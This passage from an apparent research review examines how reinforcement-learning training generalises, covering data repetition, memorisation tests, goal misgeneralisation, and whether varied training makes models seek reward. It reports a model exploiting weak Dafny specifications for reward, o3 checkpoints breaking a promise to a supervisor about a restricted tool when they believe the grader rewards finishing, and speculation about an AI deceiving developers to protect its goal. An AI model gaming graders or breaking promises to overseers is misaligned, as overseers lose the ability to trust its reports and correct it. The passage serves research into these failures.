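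By step 1,400, the sail problem had been used in training about 179,000 times. The two results need not conflict, because they use different standards. Tan and colleagues test whether repeated problems are as good as fresh ones, while Wang and colleagues mostly test whether the model is better than it was before training. A model can improve on its starting point and still do worse than it would have with fresh problems.

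Repetition seems to do more harm in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites about four epochs as the usual limit before returns diminish in pretraining, although one developer reported gains up to 12 epochs on synthetic data. Pretraining teaches a model to predict exactly the same text at every repetition. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses each time, so the same prompt can still produce new evidence about what works.

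That distinction has exceptions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repeating data works better than adding more when a model learns by copying long worked solutions. The apparent effect of repetition also depends on how it is measured. When the InstructGPT researchers trained on human demonstrations for 16 epochs, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first epoch, but human ratings of the model's responses kept improving.

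A repeated problem is useful only while the model sometimes gets it wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of K responses contains both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

If a model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of eight independent responses has a 99% chance of containing both successes and failures when p is 0.5, but only a 34% chance when p is 0.95. *Prompt replay* (2026) uses this fact to speed up training by storing prompts that the model solves about half the time and reusing them after a pause, with new responses. Its settings limit how often a prompt can return, because heavier reuse of a small set raises the risk of overfitting.

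### When training and validation scores diverge

A growing gap between training and validation scores is the usual sign of memorisation, but other faults can look similar. Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives an example from Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks by proof whether a program meets its written specification. A 7-billion-parameter model earned full reward for a program that passed the verifier and partial reward for one that compiled but failed verification.

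| Point in training | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.022 |
| Step 430 (11.3 epochs) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500 (13.2 epochs) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

The gap grew from 0.01 to 0.21 in less than two epochs. In the thesis, Tan interprets this as overfitting, which is plausible after 13 passes through the data. However, part of the jump may be noise, because this is a single run and the training figure comes from a sample of tasks.

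Tan found a more serious fault in the validation reward by inspecting the model's programs for five validation tasks. Some of the programs exploited weak specifications. One task about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least zero, so the model returned 0. Another specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. These tricks earned full reward on tasks the model had never trained on. As with the green goals, the held-out tasks came from the same source as the training tasks and shared their flaw, so rewards on them could not expose it.

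Tan then filtered out tasks with trivial or badly flawed specifications and trained again on 919 of the remaining 1,149. Validation reward peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. This decline doesn't look like memorisation, because training reward fell as well, from 0.197 to 0.090.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failure caused by the design of the reward. The reward was a sum of several terms, of which correctness was the hardest to earn. The training reward reached about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A developer can distinguish this kind of failure from memorisation by applying the same reward function to held-out tasks. If the held-out reward rises while accuracy falls, the reward design is the problem. If the held-out reward falls while the training reward rises, memorisation is the more likely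 cause.

### Agents trained in one environment and tested in others

Language-model agents that act over many steps allow a closer comparison with the maze experiments. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained each agent in one of five environments and tested it in all five: a shopping website (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

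| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.59 | 86.50 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 31.19 | 46.12 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 33.63 | 80.88 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 26.56 | 92.00 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 67.00 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

The agents gained 41 points on average in the environments where they trained and 3.4 points in others. They generalised well within an environment, though. Training on only the easier WebShop tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. So the agents did more than memorise tasks, but much of what they learned applied only to one environment's rules and interface.

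Agents trained on SearchQA learned to write short search queries instead of pasting in the whole instruction. This skill carried over to WebShop, where their score rose from 28.59 to 47.07. Training on BabyAI instead cut the WebShop score to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agents coming to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. Results for the smaller 3B model complicate this explanation, because BabyAI training raised its WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36 but lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.19 to 4.50.

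*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found losses more often than gains. The starting point was a Llama model that had already practised on examples from three of the four environments. Reinforcement learning in any one environment lowered the model's success rate in the other three. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's results, in per cent. The last column is for agents trained with irrelevant text added to what they saw.

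| Training environment | Gain there | Other three, before | Other three, after | After, with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 35.7 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| SciWorld (laboratory tasks) | 20.2 | 24.8 | 22.5 | – |

(For the ALFWorld agent's score on WebShop, the paper gives 30.5 in one place and 17.8 in another. The table uses 30.5, and the lower figure would make its loss larger.)

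The difference between the two studies may come from the starting models. The Llama model had been prepared for the test environments, so it had specific skills to lose. The Qwen models had no such preparation, so even unrelated practice may have taught them something basic, such as how to issue a valid command.

The added text was a form of domain randomisation. In a household task, it might mention that the wall is blue or that a monitor shows a shopping page. Liu and colleagues added it to about half of the training runs and left the goals and rewards unchanged. Adding it recovered nearly all of the lost performance for the WebShop agent but much less for the others. It probably helped because the agents had to learn which parts of the description mattered.

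They also observed that the agents trained on Sokoban and SciWorld lost the least, and suggested that long descriptions and long tasks make an environment better for training. They compared only four environments, so many other differences could explain the ranking. Realism doesn't seem to be essential, since training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles did less damage than training on ALFWorld's household chores.

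### Spending a fixed budget on more environments

If an agent learns habits in one environment that don't transfer, a developer can train it in others too. Xi and colleagues found that agents trained this way lost little of what they already knew. After training on WebShop and then on TextCraft, the 7B model scored 82.50 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.88 from TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.50 to 86.32. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing them. But an agent can also learn bad habits in a second environment and carry them into other tasks. When BabyAI followed TextCraft, the WebShop score fell from 38.30 to 23.0.

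These experiments add training data whenever they add an environment. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, instead kept the number of problems fixed. They trained one group of models on 20,000 program-writing problems and another on 5,000 problems from each of four environments. The four tasks were writing a program, predicting a program's output, working out the input that produced a given output, and finding an input that made a program fail a test.

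The models trained on four environments did significantly better on maths benchmarks, which neither group had trained on. On coding problems, they were slightly less likely to succeed at the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The single-environment models overfitted to easy coding tasks and did worse on medium ones, a problem the four-environment models avoided. In a separate comparison, raising the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 did not improve performance proportionally, and performance levelled off early with either number.

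The result resembles those of the experiments that spread 50 demonstrations over several mazes, but it doesn't prove that the number of environments was the cause. Predicting what a program will do requires step-by-step calculation, which may help with maths even if a model trains on nothing else. Training separate models on 20,000 problems from each of the other three environments would test that explanation.

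Developers also lack a settled way to measure how different two environments are. Li and colleagues report that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less work on measuring diversity. The number of environments is a poor measure of diversity if several of them teach the same habit.

### Tests for memorised prompts

The simplest test is to reword a training problem, or change its names or numbers, and see whether the model can still solve it. This is the counterpart of the Jitter test, which moved a robot's objects slightly. New numbers can make a problem harder, so the tester should make the same kind of change to problems the model hasn't trained on. Suppose accuracy drops from 90% to 70% on the training problems and from 60% to 55% on the others. Then about 15 of the 20 points lost on the training problems reflect dependence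 on the original wording or numbers, and the other 5 reflect the greater difficulty.

Rewording problems may not detect a model that has memorised a solution method, so new problems are a useful second test. Exams such as AIME provide only 30 new problems a year. The score of a model with a true success rate of 50% would have a typical error of about 9 percentage points on one exam. Repeating each question eight times, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers but not the error from the exam's particular selection of 30 problems.

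Membership inference is a test of whether a particular problem was in the training data. The tester gives each problem a score and checks whether training problems tend to score higher than others. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training problem scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

Many such tests rely on the probability that the model assigns to a text, because training on a text usually makes it more probable. This works poorly after RLVR. In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers hid 64 benchmark problems among 640 training prompts. RLVR left a much weaker trace of them than supervised training did, because its reward never referred to the written solutions. Newer methods therefore look for other traces:

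- *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for problems on which the model's reasoning has become unusually uniform, and tests this with 300 seen and 300 unseen problems for each model.
- *LaRA* (2026) looks for differences in the model's internal layers.
- *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) trains the model further to reproduce a candidate text, since texts from the training data are easier to recover. It reached an AUROC of 85.9% on AIME problems that the researchers had deliberately included in post-training.

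The choice of unseen problems can distort these results. *LaRA* compares 30 training problems with 30 from AIME 2026. The new exam can't have been in older training data, but it may differ in style or difficulty, and a test could detect those differences instead of whether a problem was in the training data. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* reduces this risk by adding half of an exam's problems to a large training set and keeping the other half as the unseen group.

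Even a perfect membership test wouldn't show whether a model's success depends on having seen a problem. Late in Wang and colleagues' experiment, a reader could have told immediately from the garbled responses that the sail problem was training data, yet the model still solved problems it had never trained on.

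## Whether varied training teaches the intended preference

Training in more environments can stop an agent from memorising a single environment, because it removes strategies that work in only one. The agent may still learn the wrong goal if a strategy that works in all the training environments has little to do with what the designer wanted.

### The coin at the end of the level

The CoinRun agents that solved 98% of new levels may have been looking for the coin or just running to the right, where the coin always was. To find out, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on varied levels with the coin in its usual place, then moved it to a random spot. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and kept going to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

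A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% of a baseline agent. Even an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it along the way. The paper suggests that the extra 3.63 percentage points may come only from avoiding monsters and lava, in which case training on 100,000 levels taught the agent nothing about coins.

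Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher shares reduced them further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find the coin anywhere in the level even when training had placed it only within the rightmost 20%. Agents therefore needed some levels that separated the coin from the end of the level, and a larger total number of levels was no substitute.

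The 2% figure doesn't hold in every game. In one maze experiment, the agent was a mouse and the cheese was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and the mouse kept relying on the location until that region was quite large.

Their other experiments produced wrong goals that had nothing to do with location:

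- In one maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow line in a random place. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
- In another, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

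Both the policy and the critic of the CoinRun agent learned something wrong. The critic is a network, used in training, that estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 runs that got that far, even though the critic gave its highest value to standing at the wall. Although the two networks had trained together on the same levels with a correct reward, they had learned different substitutes for the coin.

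Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to tell whether an agent is pursuing a wrong goal or repeating a memorised route. They compare the average probability of its trajectory under many possible goals with the average under arbitrary rules of behaviour. In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was goal-directed when it walked efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

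### Looking for the levels that separate two goals

If a few levels are enough to correct the goal, a designer would like to find them without first guessing the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a training method that can do this in principle. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the wrong goal can score far below the maximum for the right one.

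Suppose the cheese in a maze is in the corner in 99% of levels. One policy always takes the shortest route to the corner, and loses 0.9 of the available reward whenever the cheese is elsewhere. A second policy always goes to the cheese but takes slightly slow routes, losing 0.01 in every level.

| Policy | Average loss in training | Loss in its worst level |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect route to the corner | 0.009 | 0.9 |
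| Slow route to the cheese | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training maximises the average score, so it slightly favours the policy with the wrong goal. With enough training the second policy would find faster routes and score higher, but real training stops before reaching the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall at which training stops, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can count as good enough. When rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, this policy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most the share of distinguishing levels.

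Minimax-regret training minimises the loss in the right-hand column instead. A second program, the adversary, repeatedly chooses the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese away from the corner, because those are the levels where the agent loses score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case loss is also within ε of the best average score on any mix of the available levels. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy achieves zero loss in all of them. The guarantee is weaker when the agent sees only part of the level.

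The adversary has to look for the largest regret, because if it looked only for the lowest score, it would choose levels in which no agent can reach the cheese.

In grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced agents with the wrong goal, and regret-based methods did so less often. The regret-based methods didn't always find a policy with the smallest worst-case loss, and some of their agents still misgeneralised, though the more advanced methods failed less.

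This has limited use in reward learning because it assumes that the designer can create distinguishing levels and that the reward is right in those levels. A designer who has comparisons only from ordinary levels can't assume the second. If the learned reward is for reaching the corner, an agent that goes there has zero regret under that reward, so the adversary gains nothing by moving the cheese. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping several candidate rewards and asking the expert for a new demonstration, whereas minimax regret takes the reward as given.

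### Goals left over from earlier training

Designers may also hope to correct a goal later by adding a second round of training with different tasks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested which goals agents learn from such sequences. Their agents learned to reach an object, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Every run used a new maze, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a layout. But adding more mazes with a red cross doesn't show whether the goal is red things, crosses or only red crosses.

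The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, covering three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second object, which gave 108 agents including the originals. To measure preferences, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

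Brown and Young fitted a score to each object for each agent and predicted the agent's choice between two objects from the difference in their scores, as the Bradley-Terry model does for people. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. This was surprising because nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects.

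Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. But Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred colour to shape when it chose the yellow gem. Both sets of agents learned from images in mazes yet differed in their preferences, so it seems unsafe to assume that networks in general favour either colour or shape.

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the preference for that feature and limited the preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings would value red more, and rings less, than one might expect from its latest task. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

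Brown and Young also show that a simple model with a few hidden quantities can predict these preferences from the training history alone. In the model, each stage is a series of small steps towards whatever earns reward, starting from the values at the end of the previous stage. The agents are tiny, the tasks are artificial, and no second stage was designed to correct a mistaken goal from the first. Still, the results suggest that distinguishing levels may work less well at the end of training than at the beginning.

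### A strategy that works wherever there is a grader

A distinguishing level punishes an agent that wants the corner, but not one that works out what the level rewards and does that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a program that checks answers or a reward model learned from human comparisons. A model that takes well-rewarded actions without representing a grader is not a reward-seeker.

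Højmark and colleagues note that widening the range of training tasks, the usual remedy for a wrong goal, may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards can get full reward on every task, so training doesn't penalise it. Its behaviour differs from that of a model with the intended goal only when the grader is absent or mistaken. If the reward is learned, a competent reward-seeker would exploit the reward model's errors wherever it recognised them.

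Training doesn't have to produce reward-seeking. The essay *Physics of RL* notes that, in the extreme case, a model could store a lookup table of good actions for every training environment. The essay uses a small mathematical model to examine when training would favour reasoning about reward instead. It builds on Redwood Research's behavioural selection model, in which training strengthens a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to rewarded behaviour.

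Suppose a language model reasons about reward in a share p of its attempts. Those attempts earn a on average, and the others earn b. Its expected reward is

R = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

The essay calls b the local skill, since it consists of habits that work in one environment, and calls a − b the skill gap. The outcome also depends on learnability, which is how fast a skill or tendency improves with practice, and transfer, which is how much an improvement in one environment carries over to others.

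If training follows the gradient of R and both tendencies are equally learnable, the log-odds of reasoning about reward rise in proportion to p(1 − p)(a − b), and the log-odds of local success rise in proportion to (1 − p)b(1 − b). Suppose reasoning about reward always earns the full reward (a = 1) but occurs in only 1% of attempts (p = 0.01), while the local skill earns 0.3 (b = 0.3). The rates are then about 0.007 for reasoning about reward and 0.21 for the local skill, which improves 30 times as fast. The local skill closes most of the gap before reward-seeking spreads, so training in a single environment produces something close to the lookup table.

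Now add environments, each with its own full share of training. Assume that the tendency to reason about reward carries over completely and local skills don't carry over at all. Every environment then pushes the shared tendency upwards, but each local skill still has only its own environment to learn from. Solving the equations gives these results:

| Environments | Share of attempts that reason about reward once local skills earn 0.99 |
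|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 14 | 99% |

The switch happens abruptly between 13 and 14 environments. If reasoning about reward started at 0.1% instead of 1%, the switch would take about 130 environments. The essay describes this relationship as a scaling law. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to take over, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

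These numbers follow from the assumptions and are not estimates for any real system. If local skills carried over as well as reward-seeking does, this simplified version would give 1.1% however many environments there were. The essay's own simulations use less strict assumptions, placing up to 10,000 environments at various distances from one another and letting transfer depend on distance. Reward-seeking still rose with variety, as long as it had an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills. The essay presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis and proposes testing it on small models in which researchers can measure or set these quantities.

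### Objections to the toy model

Several readers questioned the essay's model in comments, and one wanted it to include the difficulty of learning. If local skills are hard to learn and reward-seeking does the same job everywhere, reward-seeking should win out even from a very low starting point. But reward-seeking may depend on local skill, since knowing that a grader rewards working programs doesn't help a model that can't write one. If so, the reader argued, there would be no reason to learn reward-seeking. A footnote in the essay concludes that reward-seeking would take over more easily if it benefited from local skills but not the reverse. The two views seem to differ on whether thinking about the grader adds anything once the model has the skill.

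Another comment notes that arithmetic also works across many environments but is not reward-seeking. This matters more for the question of variety, because most of the general abilities developers want would benefit from varied training in the same way. The toy model includes only reward-seeking and local habits, so it leaves out general skills that serve the intended goal. If such a skill earned as much reward and transferred as well as reward-seeking, the model's argument would give no reason to expect reward-seeking to beat it.

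Readers also disagreed about which failures involve reward-seeking. One gave the example of an AI that should promote dumbbells but learns to promote dumbbells with arms attached. This reader thought the AI might deceive its developers to pursue that goal, without thinking about reward directly. Another replied that this was ordinary misgeneralisation, which might go undetected but would not resist detection. To protect its goal from being changed by training, the AI would have to reason about how training rewards it. The CoinRun agents misgeneralised in the ordinary way and had no concept of a grader.

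Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Methods that help well-intentioned behaviour earn nearly as much reward as they do would weaken the training pressure towards all of them.

### Measuring what training selects

The toy model assumes a mechanism, whereas two later papers try to measure how training changes a model's traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Give each response a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it mentions the grader and 0 if not. Let w be the factor by which an update changes the probability of that response. Then

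change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) + average change in s.

The first term, selection, is positive when responses with the trait become more likely. The second, transmission, is any change in the score of the same response, averaged over the updated model's responses. If 10% of responses have a trait and an update makes each of them 1.5 times as likely, the selection term is 0.05 and the share rises to 15%.

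The paper tested this on a language model training on school maths problems. It used the model's internal features as traits and kept their scores for a given response fixed, so that only selection could act. A feature's initial association with reward predicted the direction in which it moved, but features differed in how far they moved and along what path.

Selection depends on a trait's association with reward, so a trait can spread even if it never causes success. Running to the right was associated with reward in every ordinary CoinRun level, so selection favoured it as consistently as it favoured looking for coins. Variety weakens selection for a habit such as jumping at one particular block, which helps in one level but is useless or harmful in others. The experiment used a single collection of maths problems and did not test variety.

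Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a separate framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find and change the cause of an unwanted trait. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. But a method can correctly explain how a trait spread in a training run without showing that variety in the training caused the spread.

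To isolate the effect of variety, researchers would have to keep total computation fixed, because otherwise more environments also mean more training. In the toy model, when training in one environment has brought the local skill to just over 0.99, reward-seeking is still at 1.1%. If the same amount of training is spread over so many environments that no local skill has time to improve from 0.3, reward-seeking reaches 50%. It gains because the local skills stay weak. A general skill that served the intended goal would gain in the same way, so variety alone doesn't determine which general strategy wins.

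### Measurements on o3 and Olmo

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, that is, versions saved at different points in one training run. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Asking a model what it wants would be unreliable, and so would describing a grader in the prompt, because the model may recognise the test. They therefore changed what the model believed:

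1. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, describing what a grader rewards and what another party prefers. In one set, the grader rewards one style of code and users want another.
2. They trained one copy of the checkpoint on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

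The second party is necessary because a helpful model that learns what the grader likes may conclude that users like it too. Models did make inferences like this in early trials with one party. Giving the two parties opposing preferences removes the ambiguity. Similarly, when earlier goals were all green, a maze with a blue goal and a green dead end separates seeking the goal from seeking green.

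The model's tendency to side with the grader rose from early to late checkpoints on average across 14 coding tests, more strongly in some tests than in others. The balance between other pairs of parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

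| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so testing only under that condition would have made it look better.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. For one coding style, the gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests. They also report in their summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a second model with weaker cheating habits changed much less, as it should if the method works.

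These results are good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to its grader during this run. They can't show that variety was responsible, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare the run with one that had the same amount of training on fewer environments. Longer training alone could produce the same trend, and so could a growing ability to recognise when a grader is present.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the measurement on Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The effect did not appear. This counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't contradict the o3 result, since the models and their training differ in many ways. The study compared Olmo 3 before and after training but, like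 the o3 study, didn't vary the number of environments, so it doesn't test the effect of variety.

A direct test would train several copies of one model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, but vary the number of environments between copies, using one, ten or a hundred. Researchers could then use contrasting documents to measure how far each copy follows its grader. Sancaktar and colleagues used this training design in their coding experiment, but measured performance rather than motives.

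Good behaviour can also spread between environments. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment that added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health scenarios alone also improved results on tests of deception and cheating, so the benefit didn't require examples from every field. This suggests that a designer can influence which general strategy a model learns by rewarding the intended one directly. But the scores alone can't rule out that the model was seeking reward and improved because it recognised the benchmarks as tests.
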